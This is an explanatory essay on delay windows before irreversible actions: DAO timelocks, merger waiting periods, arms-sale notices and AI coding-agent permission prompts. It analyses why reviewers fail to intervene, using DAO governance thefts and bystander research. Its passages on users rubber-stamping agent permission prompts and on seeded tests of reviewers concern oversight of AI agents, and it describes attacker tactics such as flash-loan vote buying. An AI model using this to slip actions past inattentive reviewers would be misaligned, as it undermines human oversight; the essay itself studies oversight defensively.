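# Unwatched delay windows: when a mandatory pause leads to human intervention and when it does not

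## What is a delay window, and what has to happen for the time to be used?

A delay window is the time between when someone announces or queues an action and when it takes effect. During this time, the pending action can still be stopped. Laws, company rules and computer code set these windows for actions that are hard to reverse, such as moving a treasury, merging two competitors or deleting a database. The wait usually exists to give people time to find a mistake or an attack. Some windows regularly lead to an investigation, while others run out with no sign that anybody looked.

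A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a blockchain organisation whose funds and rules are controlled by code and by the votes of people who hold its tokens. Many DAOs have a delay window called a timelock. After a proposal wins its vote, the timelock code prevents it from being executed until a set time has passed. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs. Among those that vote on the blockchain itself, nine had no such delay and the rest had delays of one to three days.

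Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then, in most cases, wait 30 days before closing the deal. This waiting period is a delay window that the law imposes, during which an agency may object. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares the work with the Department of Justice, explains that the reviewing agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or extend it by demanding more documents.

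AI agents are programs in which a language model runs commands and changes files to complete a task. They can open a delay window many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode (no longer the default) that shows the user a permission prompt asking for approval before most commands run. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the program pauses until it receives an answer, and it can stay paused indefinitely.

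In each case the delay only gives people an opportunity to act. A timelock does not require anyone to read the proposal. Developers do not always intend the delay for intervention, either. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the documentation for a widely used version of the code, justifies the delay as a chance for users who disagree with a decision to leave before it takes effect. Users who leave in time protect their own money, but the action still runs.

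### Four steps from delay to intervention

A reviewer is a person or program that examines pending actions and can object to them. For the window to end in an intervention, a reviewer has to do four things:

1. notice that the pending action exists;
2. understand what it will do, and that this is harmful;
3. treat the problem as their own job;
4. have the power to stop the action, and use it before the window closes.

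Noticing is the easiest step to overlook, because designers tend to assume that someone reads a public or official record. The economist Thomas Wollmann, who studies mergers too small to require a filing, points out that governments cannot block what they do not see (*How to Get Away with Merger*). Understanding an action is hard when its description differs from its payload, the code or instructions that will actually run. People in a group tend to feel less responsible for acting, since each can assume that someone else will. They may also lack the power to intervene, because a control can exist on paper and still change nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such controls pseudo-options in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and give the example of a stop button that does not work.

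Researchers in several fields have arrived at similar sequences. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley divided a bystander's response to an emergency into five steps, which *Empowering bystanders* applies to bullying in universities: notice the event, interpret it as a real problem, assume responsibility, decide how to help, and act. A failure at an early step ends the process. Cranor's checklist for computer security, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, includes similar failures: a person may miss a warning, misread it, or lack the motive or ability to obey it. She also separates understanding a warning from knowing what to do about it, and many warnings leave people with only the first.

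Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably reduce risk only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Knowledge here means both noticing what is happening and understanding it. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which anyone can lose in a dull enough job. Employers have the least control over intentions, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

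### The arithmetic of the chain

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of an intervention against a harmful pending action is a product:

P(intervention) = P(notice) × P(understand, given notice) × P(take responsibility, given both) × P(stop in time, given all three)

Every factor after P(notice) is a conditional probability, calculated only over the cases that got through the earlier steps. The factors can therefore be multiplied even when the steps influence one another, as they usually do. For example, someone whose job is to check the queue is also more likely to notice what is in it. The numbers in the table are invented.

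| Situation | Notice | Understand | Take responsibility | Stop in time | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| People rarely look | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| People rarely look, all else is perfect | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Nobody can cancel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, about a third of harmful actions still get through. The chance of intervention is the product of the four steps' success rates, so it cannot exceed the lowest of them. When one step is much weaker than the rest, improving the others achieves little. For example, if people notice only one action in five and the other three steps each work nine times in ten, the chance of intervention is 0.15. Perfecting those three steps raises it to 0.20, while increasing the noticing rate to 0.9 raises it to 0.66.

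The formula is for bookkeeping and doesn't model how people think. Cranor warns that people skip and repeat steps in her own framework, and a reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal may well ask a colleague and come back to it. Several people can also share the steps, with one raising the alarm and another cancelling, but the handover must then happen before the time is up.

People may also notice a problem in time and still not act. Ohio State University's *Cyberbystanders* (2015) describes an experiment in which 221 students filled in surveys while a chat window on the same screen showed a scripted bully abusing a fellow participant. About 68% said later that they had noticed, and 10% of those, or about 7% of all the students, intervened directly. Many of the others said they had wanted to respond but were unsure what to do. Nearly 70% of those who noticed and kept quiet gave the bully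 a bad review after the incident, when it could no longer help the victim. This setting differs greatly from a review queue, and the figure for noticing is self-reported. Still, about 61% of all the students noticed the abuse but did not intervene directly, roughly twice as many as the 32% who missed it.

### What extra time can and cannot do

When harmful actions go through despite the delay, lengthening the window helps only with the steps that failed for lack of time.

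Suppose a veto holder, a person with the power to cancel a pending action, has a 0.2 probability of looking at the queue on any given day, independently of other days. The chance of at least one look over *d* days is 1 − 0.8^*d*, or 0.20 for one day, 0.49 for three and 0.79 for seven. If the other three factors are each 0.9, the chance of intervention is 0.15, 0.36 and 0.58 for those delays, and no delay can raise it above 0.73, the product of those three factors. If the veto holder never looks at the queue, the chance of intervention is zero however long the delay is.

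Now suppose that someone is certain to notice the problem, but only one in ten of the people who understand it consider it theirs to solve. The chance of intervention is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.08, however long the window is, because a longer window does not make anyone responsible for the problem.

More time helps with understanding and power in some cases but not others. An analyst who needs six hours to work through a payload can finish if the window grows from two hours to eight, but gains little from a further week. A committee that must collect signatures before it can cancel also needs time. If the code includes no way to cancel, a longer window gives users more time to leave but does not help reviewers. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 15 had no veto holder or anyone else who could hold back a malicious proposal after it had won its vote.

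### How windows go unused

Sometimes nobody looks. The malicious proposal that emptied Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, in April 2022 had been waiting in public for about a day.

Sometimes a person looks but approves by habit, without examining the item, which is called rubber-stamping. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, a rate so high that many of them are probably clicking by reflex, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

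Sometimes people see the problem but cannot act on it. The US president must notify Congress 15 or 30 days before concluding a major arms sale, but Congress has never blocked one through a resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) found that this was still true. The resolution must become law, so a president who wants the sale can veto it, and the notice period continues while Congress is in recess.

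These failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. If nobody looked, an alert is the natural fix. But if people already approve by habit, more alerts may strengthen the habit. Cranor cautions that frequent warnings about minor hazards can lead people to ignore serious ones too. Neither alerts nor better attention will help a reviewer who has no way to cancel.

These failures are often difficult to tell apart from the outside because they can all look the same afterward, with an action having taken effect without an objection. Yuan Finance, a DAO, lost money to a malicious proposal that its veto holder did not cancel. Pahari and colleagues conclude that veto holders must keep track of every open proposal. That is sound advice if the veto holder never saw this one, but the inaction is equally consistent with the veto holder having seen the proposal and misjudged it.

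### What silence means

Every window needs a silence rule, which determines what happens if the time ends with no response. Under merger law, the companies may close the deal once the waiting period expires. Arms sales work the same way, and timelocks generally do too. Permission prompts work the opposite way, keeping an agent's command paused until someone answers. When Claude Code runs unattended in Manual mode, it denies any call that needs approval unless the user has arranged that approval beforehand, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

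The silence rule determines what happens when one of the four steps fails. If silence permits the action, any such failure lets a harmful action through, which happens about 85% of the time when the chance of noticing is 0.2. If silence blocks the action, one that nobody notices stays on hold, and a harmful action goes through only if someone approves it. Harmless actions have to wait too, and people who tire of waiting have a reason to approve quickly. Blocking on silence therefore protects against absent reviewers but does little about reviewers who approve without checking.

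### Measuring intervention

Two easily confused rates describe how a group of reviewers behaves. The stop rate is the share of all pending actions that reviewers block or send back. The catch rate is the share of harmful pending actions that they block.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 actions in a queue are harmful. A reviewer who blocks 30 actions, including 2 of the harmful ones, has a stop rate of 3% and a catch rate of 20%. A reviewer who blocks only the 10 harmful actions has a stop rate of 1% and a catch rate of 100%. The stop rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or skilled.

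The stop rate is simple to compute from records, but the catch rate is harder because nobody has a complete list of the harmful actions that reviewers missed. One solution is a seeded test, in which the organisers place a harmless but bad-looking item in the queue and see whether anyone blocks it. For permission prompts, users reject 3% in ordinary use, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous-looking commands that Anthropic had planted. The second figure is far more informative about safety, although the testers were working on a project that was not their own.

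### Deterrence

Both rates miss one way a window can work. People who expect a review may drop a harmful plan before submitting it, or change it until it is acceptable, leaving the reviewer nothing to block. The Congressional Research Service notes that opposition in Congress has changed the timing and content of some arms sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Pahari and colleagues similarly argue that a veto holder would have discouraged the people who bought up votes to push a proposal through the Compound DAO in July 2024.

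Claims about deterrence are hard to check because they concern events that did not happen, but merger law provides a rare test. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) recounts that in 2001 the United States raised the asset threshold for takeover notification from $10 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes practically all of the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny. The old rule had evidently been preventing mergers that never appeared on any list of blocked deals. But it was backed by an agency that investigated and sued, and a delay that nobody is known to watch gives an attacker much less reason to hold back.

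## Which malicious DAO proposals waited in public without being noticed?

DAOs are useful for studying unused delay windows because a blockchain keeps a public, time-stamped record of every proposal and vote. After a theft, investigators can work out how long the proposal was open, what its payload contained and how many people voted against it, but not who read it and did nothing. In the best-known cases, the response failed at different points, from noticing the proposal to stopping it, and only one case clearly shows that nobody was watching during the delay.

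### The life of a proposal

DAOs differ in their rules, but where token holders vote on the blockchain itself ("on-chain"), a proposal usually goes through five stages.

1. Submission: someone posts a description and a payload. Most DAOs require the proposer to hold a minimum number of tokens, the proposal threshold.
2. Voting delay: nobody can vote yet. At the end of the delay the code takes a snapshot of token balances, which fixes how many votes each person has.
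3. Vote: for a set period, usually a few days, token holders vote for or against. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes.
4. Queue: anyone can run a function that checks the result and puts the proposal in the timelock, if the DAO has one.
5. Execution: when the timelock expires, anyone can trigger the payload.

Many communities also expect a forum discussion or a trial poll before the formal vote. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), points out that these steps are often only social conventions. An attacker can therefore skip them. The ways to stop a proposal depend on how far it has advanced.

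| Stage | How someone can stop the proposal |
|---|---|
| Voting delay | The proposer or a veto holder cancels it. Opponents can gather votes but not yet cast them. |
| Vote | Token holders vote it down, or the proposer or a veto holder cancels it. |
| Queue | The proposer or a veto holder cancels it. Votes against it no longer count. |
| Execution | Nobody can. |

Few DAOs have all of these safeguards. Among the 24 on-chain DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, nine let the proposer cancel and 11 have a veto holder. Anyone can generally also cancel a proposal if the proposer's holdings fall below the threshold, but somebody has to notice the drop. At Indexed Finance in November 2023, an attacker sold his tokens before the vote ended, and nobody used this rule to cancel his proposal.

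The other 24 DAOs in the study vote off-chain, on a website, and rely on a small trusted group to carry out the result. That group can block a malicious proposal by doing nothing. In an on-chain DAO, the attacker can trigger execution personally, so the proposal goes through if everyone else does nothing. Missing safeguards therefore matter most in the on-chain half of the sample, where nine DAOs, more than a third, have no execution delay. Across the whole sample, 15 DAOs lack any oversight. Seven DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, combine the three weaknesses that attackers exploited at Compound in 2024: anyone can quickly buy votes, the rules allow a decisive vote at the last minute, and nobody has the power to cancel afterward.

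The delay window for a malicious DAO proposal runs from submission to execution. An attacker can avoid notice for most of this window by holding back votes until the end, because a proposal without support looks certain to fail. People who don't worry about a proposal until it gathers votes can react only between the decisive vote and execution, and that interval can be zero.

### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one US dollar. According to the timeline in *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022), the attacker submitted a proposal at 08:38 on Saturday 16 April 2022 and executed it at 12:24 the next day, Easter Sunday. The development team's statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), gives the same time for the theft. The proposal was therefore public for nearly 28 hours.

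Beanstalk's code could execute a proposal in two ways. On the ordinary route, a proposal with a majority could run only after voting closed. On the emergency route, it could run while voting was still open if 24 hours had passed since submission and two thirds of the votes supported it. The attacker waited 24 hours, then took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion, which is a loan received and repaid within one blockchain transaction. Depositing that money in Beanstalk gave the attacker 79% of the votes, according to the security firm Halborn. The same transaction then executed the proposal, moved the assets out and repaid the loan.

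This sequence explains why some accounts describe an attack without a delay. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, blames a "lack of execution delay", and Feichtinger and colleagues write that the attacker could execute the proposal immediately. Both are correct that there was no delay between the vote and execution, but more than a day passed between submission and execution, as gmhacker.eth also explains.

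The vote count on the Saturday would also have caused little alarm, because the attacker had not yet used the flash loan to borrow the votes. A campaign to vote no would have failed too, because the attacker's 79% of the votes would have cleared the two-thirds threshold even if every other holder had objected. Only someone who understood the payload and could switch the mechanism off could have stopped the attack.

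At least some of Beanstalk's developers, who were among the people best placed to intervene, noticed the malicious proposal but did not understand what it would do. The attacker had disguised it as a donation to Ukraine. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* quotes the developers telling a public meeting after the theft, "We thought it was very strange". They added that they had not realised an attack was in progress. Their account contradicts Halborn's conclusion that the proposal "apparently went unnoticed".

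The Beanstalk team may also have had the power to act. Once the theft was under way, it temporarily shut off governance and paused the protocol. It is unknown whether the team could have done the same a day earlier, or would have frozen a system holding its users' money because of one odd donation request. Beanstalk Farms put the loss at about $77 million of users' assets. Estimates of around $180 million also count Beanstalk's own tokens.

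### Synthetify and Build Finance

Synthetify, a finance project on the Solana blockchain, is the clearest case of a window that nobody watched. Its DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that an attacker bought enough tokens to submit proposals and hold more than the three biggest holders. Over two months the attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals, each open to a vote for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid malicious code in a proposal. It passed without opposition, and on 17 October 2023 the attacker gained access to the assets the DAO controlled.

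The spam let the attacker measure how closely members were watching. If each proposal independently had a probability *p* of provoking a response, the chance that 20 in a row would provoke none is (1 − *p*)^20, which is about 0.05 when *p* is 0.14. After 20 proposals without a response, the attacker could be fairly confident that the next one had less than a one-in-seven chance of meeting any resistance. The true chance was probably even lower, since any member who followed the DAO even occasionally had two months to react.

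Synthetify's members could have drawn the same conclusion from the same public record. A program could easily have detected a string of passed proposals with a single voter, but somebody would have had to be running one. A late discovery might not have been enough to stop the attack, because opponents also needed votes and the attacker had made sure to have more than the largest holders.

In February 2022, an attacker took over Build Finance by acquiring enough tokens to approve their own proposal, then drained nearly $500,000 in tokens. The weak point was the alert, as the DAO had reportedly lost the chat notifications that would have told its members about the proposal. A broken alert is hard to detect because members who rely on it also get no messages on days with no proposals. The losses can also exceed what the treasury holds if the attacker can create new governance tokens and use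 them to empty the pools where people trade them. Feichtinger and colleagues cite Build Finance as an example of this.

### BonkDAO

BonkDAO controlled a treasury of BONK, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke about dogs and had a market value of about $400 million in July 2026. On 6 July, BonkDAO announced that a "malicious governance proposal" had drained an estimated $20 million, according to Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency* in The Record, a security news service.

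The proposal had been open since 30 June. Its text promised reform and rewards for people who voted yes, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account of the theft. Its listed actions included a transfer of 4.4 trillion BONK to a wallet the submitter controlled. *Governance Takeovers*, by Blockaid, which sells a tool for blocking such transactions, calls this instruction hidden, but by Rekt's account anyone who read past the pitch could see it on the proposal's public page.

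To pass, the proposal needed approving votes equal to 1% of the BONK supply, or about 880 billion tokens. It had almost no support for more than five days of the six-day voting window. Rekt dates most of the attacker's buying to 4 and 5 July, when the vote was already open, and the attacker's votes to 6 July, the day it closed. Voting ended at 09:42 UTC that day, so the decisive votes were visible for ten hours at most. Because BonkDAO had set its timelock to zero seconds, the treasury funds then moved immediately.

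Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, writes that the proposal stayed live for six days without attracting scrutiny. The vote count suggests that this is slightly too strong, because holders of about 711 million BONK voted against it, a figure that the monitoring firm Hypernative (2026) also reports. Those voters had evidently seen the proposal, whether or not they understood the transfer. The attacker outvoted them by more than 1,200 to one. According to Rekt, seven wallets voted, in a DAO with some 18,000 members. If any opponents tried to rally other members, it had no visible effect on the result.

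Ordinary turnout might have been enough to defeat the attack. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, average turnout was 5% of all tokens. If holders of 2% of BONK had voted no, the attacker would have had to roughly double a purchase that had already cost over $4 million, and do so in the final hours. The people who noticed could not stop the transfer without the help of other holders, most of whom gave no sign of having noticed.

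### Takeovers that left no time to look

Blockaid counts at least seven governance takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. BonkDAO accounts for roughly nine tenths of that sum. The other six were not all cases of inattention, because in some of them there was nothing to watch.

Token of Power, a governance token on the Ethereum blockchain, had a total supply of 16,384 tokens. On 9 June an attacker who had bought just over half of the supply created, passed and executed a proposal in a single transaction. The proposal minted 10 billion new tokens for the attacker, who sold them for about $1.59 million. There was no delay between submission and execution, so no reviewer could have noticed the proposal in time. Blockaid detected the attack as it unfolded and warned the public, but by then it was too late to cancel the proposal.

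At Unicly, another project in the series, the attacker borrowed voting power for a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. At BarnBridge, which lost about $777,000 on 15 July, an attacker gained enough votes for about $600 to pass what looked like a routine software upgrade. The upgrade let the attacker use permissions that people had granted to BarnBridge years earlier and take money directly from about 50 wallets. The wallets' owners had the most to lose from the proposal, but many had probably forgotten the permissions and had no reason to follow BarnBridge's votes.

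Blockaid identifies the lack of a timelock, a delay between a proposal passing and executing, as a failure common to all the incidents. A timelock would have created a window at Token of Power, where none existed. At BonkDAO, it would have lengthened a six-day window that few people had used, though the added days would have been more informative because the attacker's winning vote would have been visible.

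### Low turnout, dormant members and missing alerts

In the cases where a window existed, few people took part in governance even before the attack. Low turnout lets an attacker win with fewer votes and leaves fewer people who might read the proposal. The 5% average that Feichtinger and colleagues found covers a wide range. Some of the DAOs in their sample required holders to assign their votes to a delegate or to themselves before voting began. In those DAOs, about a third of the assigned votes were cast on average, and in one of them about 1% were. A holder who had not assigned any votes by the time of the snapshot could not vote against a proposal, even if they heard about it early in the vote.

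Dormant projects are the extreme case, since their treasuries can still hold money after members lose interest. The operators of Neutron, a blockchain, put it into maintenance mode in June 2026. Later that year, White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports, someone spent $20,200 on votes and gained control of two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million. The attacker took out $1.8 million before operators paused Neutron and then a connected network, the Cosmos Hub. The operators responded quickly, but only after execution, and the Hub was stopped for about a day. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) reports that the attacker at Term Labs in August spent even less, about $951.

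The attack on Hifi Finance suggests that even a long formal process may not attract attention. In October 2026, an attacker won control of its DAO through a last-minute vote, and about $1 million in collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). When Feichtinger and colleagues recorded Hifi's settings in March 2024, the DAO had a voting delay of nearly two days, about five days of voting and then a timelock. It had no guardian, their term for a veto holder, and on average only 2% of its tokens voted. Unless those settings had changed, the proposal was public for about a week before it passed, and people could see the result during the timelock, but no one in particular had the power to reverse it.

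DAO communities talk mainly on X, Telegram and Discord, and Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no DAO in their sample with a more reliable way to reach its members. Members of a dormant DAO have little reason to visit its public forum, so an alert posted there would reach few of the holders whose votes could matter.

These features probably make attacks more likely to succeed, but the cases cannot prove it. Low turnout is common among DAOs that have not been robbed, so its presence in every theft is weak evidence that it was decisive. Attackers also look for DAOs with cheap votes and absent members, so stolen treasuries will tend to come from badly watched DAOs even if most DAOs are watched fairly well.

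### Thefts are easier to count than rescues

Lists of attacks are also biased toward attacks that succeeded. Feichtinger and colleagues found their 28 incidents by searching papers, audits, news articles, blog posts and tweets, and by asking experts. Although a $20 million theft appears in all of these sources, a malicious proposal that a veto holder cancels the same afternoon may not appear in any.

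Unreported rescues can make the catch rate look much lower than it is. Suppose reviewers stop 70 out of 100 malicious proposals. If all 30 thefts become public but only one rescue in ten does, a researcher will find 37 incidents, of which reviewers stopped seven. The apparent catch rate would be 19% instead of 70%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real share of rescues that go unreported.

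Some rescues reach the press. In March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on votes at Moonwell, a lending project, and pushed a malicious proposal past its quorum in roughly 11 minutes. About $1.08 million was at risk. *Moonwell hit by governance attack* (Batycka) reports that most of the votes that followed opposed the proposal, and that the project also had an emergency veto available. In August the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said that its monitoring systems had found a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury and helped to neutralise it. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that less than 48 hours remained. Binance had a reason to publicise its success that an unpaid volunteer on a DAO's veto committee might not have.

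Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to pass a malicious proposal. Five failed, and in all five a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, for example, a veto holder cancelled a bid for the treasury that had already won a majority of the votes. Yuan Finance also had a veto holder but still lost its money. Ten cases, drawn from the same public record, are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a delay window works better when a named party has the power to stop the proposal.

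The blockchain holds some evidence that the news does not. At Aave, a large lending project, proposals that had passed their vote were cancelled on nine occasions, according to Pahari and colleagues. This count does not separate foiled thefts from cancellations prompted by a coding mistake or a change in the market. Sorting them would mean reading the code each proposal would have run and asking the people who cancelled it why they did so.

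Other omissions make DAOs look safer than they are. Pahari and colleagues left out any DAO that had held no vote in the six months before May 2024, so their counts of missing safeguards cover only active DAOs. A DAO as inactive as Synthetify, which had been dormant for about ten months when it was attacked, would have been excluded. Small thefts from abandoned projects may also go unreported in the news because the members who would have raised the alarm have left.

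## When anyone may object, why does nobody?

Many rules let anyone object to a pending action. Any token holder can vote against an on-chain DAO proposal, and some blockchain systems let a stranger challenge a result. But people are less likely to act when they know that others could, which can cancel out the advantage of having many potential objectors.

### What bystanders do

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each of their New York University students alone in a room to discuss personal problems with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his microphone cut out after about two minutes. The students could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The experimenters varied how many other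 people each student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the microphone cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person in such a group reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
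| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one of *n* listeners reports, calculated as 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n* if each reports independently with probability *P*. For five listeners this is 1 − 0.69^5, or 0.84. By the time the microphone cut out, the victim was no more likely to get help from five listeners than from one, and help from five came later. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of those who believed that four others were listening had done so.

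The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help. More time did not lead them to act, since nobody who had kept quiet for three minutes reported the seizure in the remaining three. Students in the larger groups said the other listeners had not affected their behaviour, so a reviewer's assurance that they are not leaving the work to colleagues is weak evidence.

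*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later confirmed the pattern. Across 105 results from more than 7,700 participants, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous or the perpetrator was present. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were free to react than when they were actors who had agreed to do nothing or were present only virtually.

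Somebody usually helps in real street conflicts. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 91% of them, although most bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

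The people in the footage could see whether anyone had stepped in yet, and they could join someone who had. A student listening to the seizure could not see the other listeners and could suppose that one of them had already gone to help. DAO members can see from the running vote count who has objected, but not who has read the code. A count with no opposition looks the same whether a hundred members checked the code or none did. Each member may then take the others' silence as evidence that the proposal is harmless, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

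A token vote also has several features that Fischer and colleagues linked to a stronger bystander effect. Nobody is in physical danger, the attacker is usually an anonymous address, and the other members are present only online. But the findings concern emergencies, and a token vote is mostly paperwork, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists can explain the same behaviour without assuming confusion or embarrassment. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled a group of *N* people who each gain *b* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. They decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

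Let *q* be the probability that any one person stays passive. Someone who acts receives *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays passive receives *b* unless all *N* − 1 others are passive too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. If acting were worth more, everyone would act, and if it were worth less, nobody would. In a stable state where everyone behaves alike, the two must therefore be equal:

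*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The chance that all *N* people stay passive is then

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

If acting costs a fifth of what each person stands to gain, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
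| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A person alone always acts, because the benefit *b* exceeds the cost *c*. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards *c*/*b*, here 0.2. Each person's average payoff stays at *b* − *c*, so people in a group of a hundred do no better than a person alone, even though they could share the work.

The game has other stable outcomes, in which everyone expects one particular person to act. That person acts because nobody else will, the others can safely do nothing, and the group is certain to get the benefit. Any member could be that person, so strangers who cannot talk to one another have no way to agree on who it is. Appointing a veto holder solves this problem by establishing whom everyone should expect to act.

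The model assumes that acting is worthwhile for someone who is sure that nobody else will act. This may be false for a small token holder. Suppose a DAO holds $20 million and a member owns 0.001% of the tokens, so her share is $200. If checking the payload takes an afternoon that she values at $400, it isn't worthwhile for her, even if she is the only possible objector and is certain to succeed. If 100,000 such members owned the whole DAO and all reasoned this way, they would lose the $20 million.

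Her incentive is weaker still because one small vote rarely decides the result. On-chain voting also costs a transaction fee. Pahari and colleagues found that more people took part in Uniswap's free off-chain polls than in its binding on-chain votes. Delegates, who vote on behalf of other holders, have more influence, but Feichtinger and colleagues point out that delegates often own far fewer tokens than they vote with. Such delegates bear little of the loss from a theft, although a public delegate also has a reputation to protect.

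Large holders have much better reasons to act. In the March 2026 attack on Moonwell, one member alone held enough votes to defeat the malicious proposal, according to an analysis by the firm Blockful reported by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments support only half of the theory. Each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, but researchers have typically not found the predicted rise in cases where nobody acts, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), larger laboratory groups were more likely to produce a volunteer.

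In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), one, two or four bystanders could pay to stop another person from steadily losing money. Most lone bystanders paid at once. Bystanders in pairs usually waited several seconds, probably hoping that the other would pay, and those in groups of four waited even longer. Victims with more bystanders nonetheless got help sooner and more often.

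Differences between people explain this. About 30% of the subjects never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. If bystanders are drawn at random, the chance of getting only people who never help is 30% for one bystander, 9% for two and less than 1% for four.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told groups of subjects that everyone except one member had received $10, and that one volunteer could give up $1 or $4 to help that person. Depending on the conditions, between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, although someone else might have paid instead. When helping cost $1, this share was 22% if donors stayed anonymous and 36% if the experimenters named them to the room. Between 17% and 42% refused even when nobody else could help.

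If 15% of people are eager volunteers, a random group of 20 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. This makes it harder to explain why malicious proposals get past DAOs with thousands of members. One reason is that the experimenters told every subject that someone needed help, while a token holder has to discover that. Another is that a single volunteer was enough in the laboratory. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers can overcome the problem unless widespread participation is needed. A token vote does need it, because one diligent member cannot outvote an attacker who has bought millions of tokens.

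Someone who reads a payload carefully may still miss the harmful part. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* models effort as making success more likely but not certain. In that model, adding people can raise or lower the chance of success.

### When a crowd has to object again and again

Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project, had lost much of its following after a hack in 2021, but its timelock still held tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues describe two attempts to take them. On 16 November 2023, over ten hours, an attacker bought governance tokens, proposed to take control of the timelock, voted for the proposal and sold the governance tokens. One of the founders called on members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it.

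After the attacker sold his tokens, the rules allowed anyone to cancel the proposal, but nobody did. One person could have ended the threat for little more than a transaction fee, so conditions were close to ideal for a volunteer to step in. But the founder had asked for votes, and checking the attacker's balance was nobody's job.

Six days later, a second attacker bought enough tokens to outvote the members. Fearing such an attack, the members had already proposed moving the assets to a contract that nobody controlled, where they would be permanently inaccessible. That proposal was a day ahead of the attacker's, so it would run first. If it did, the attacker would get nothing and the members would lose everything, so the two sides negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO then gave control of the timelock to a group of former contributors.

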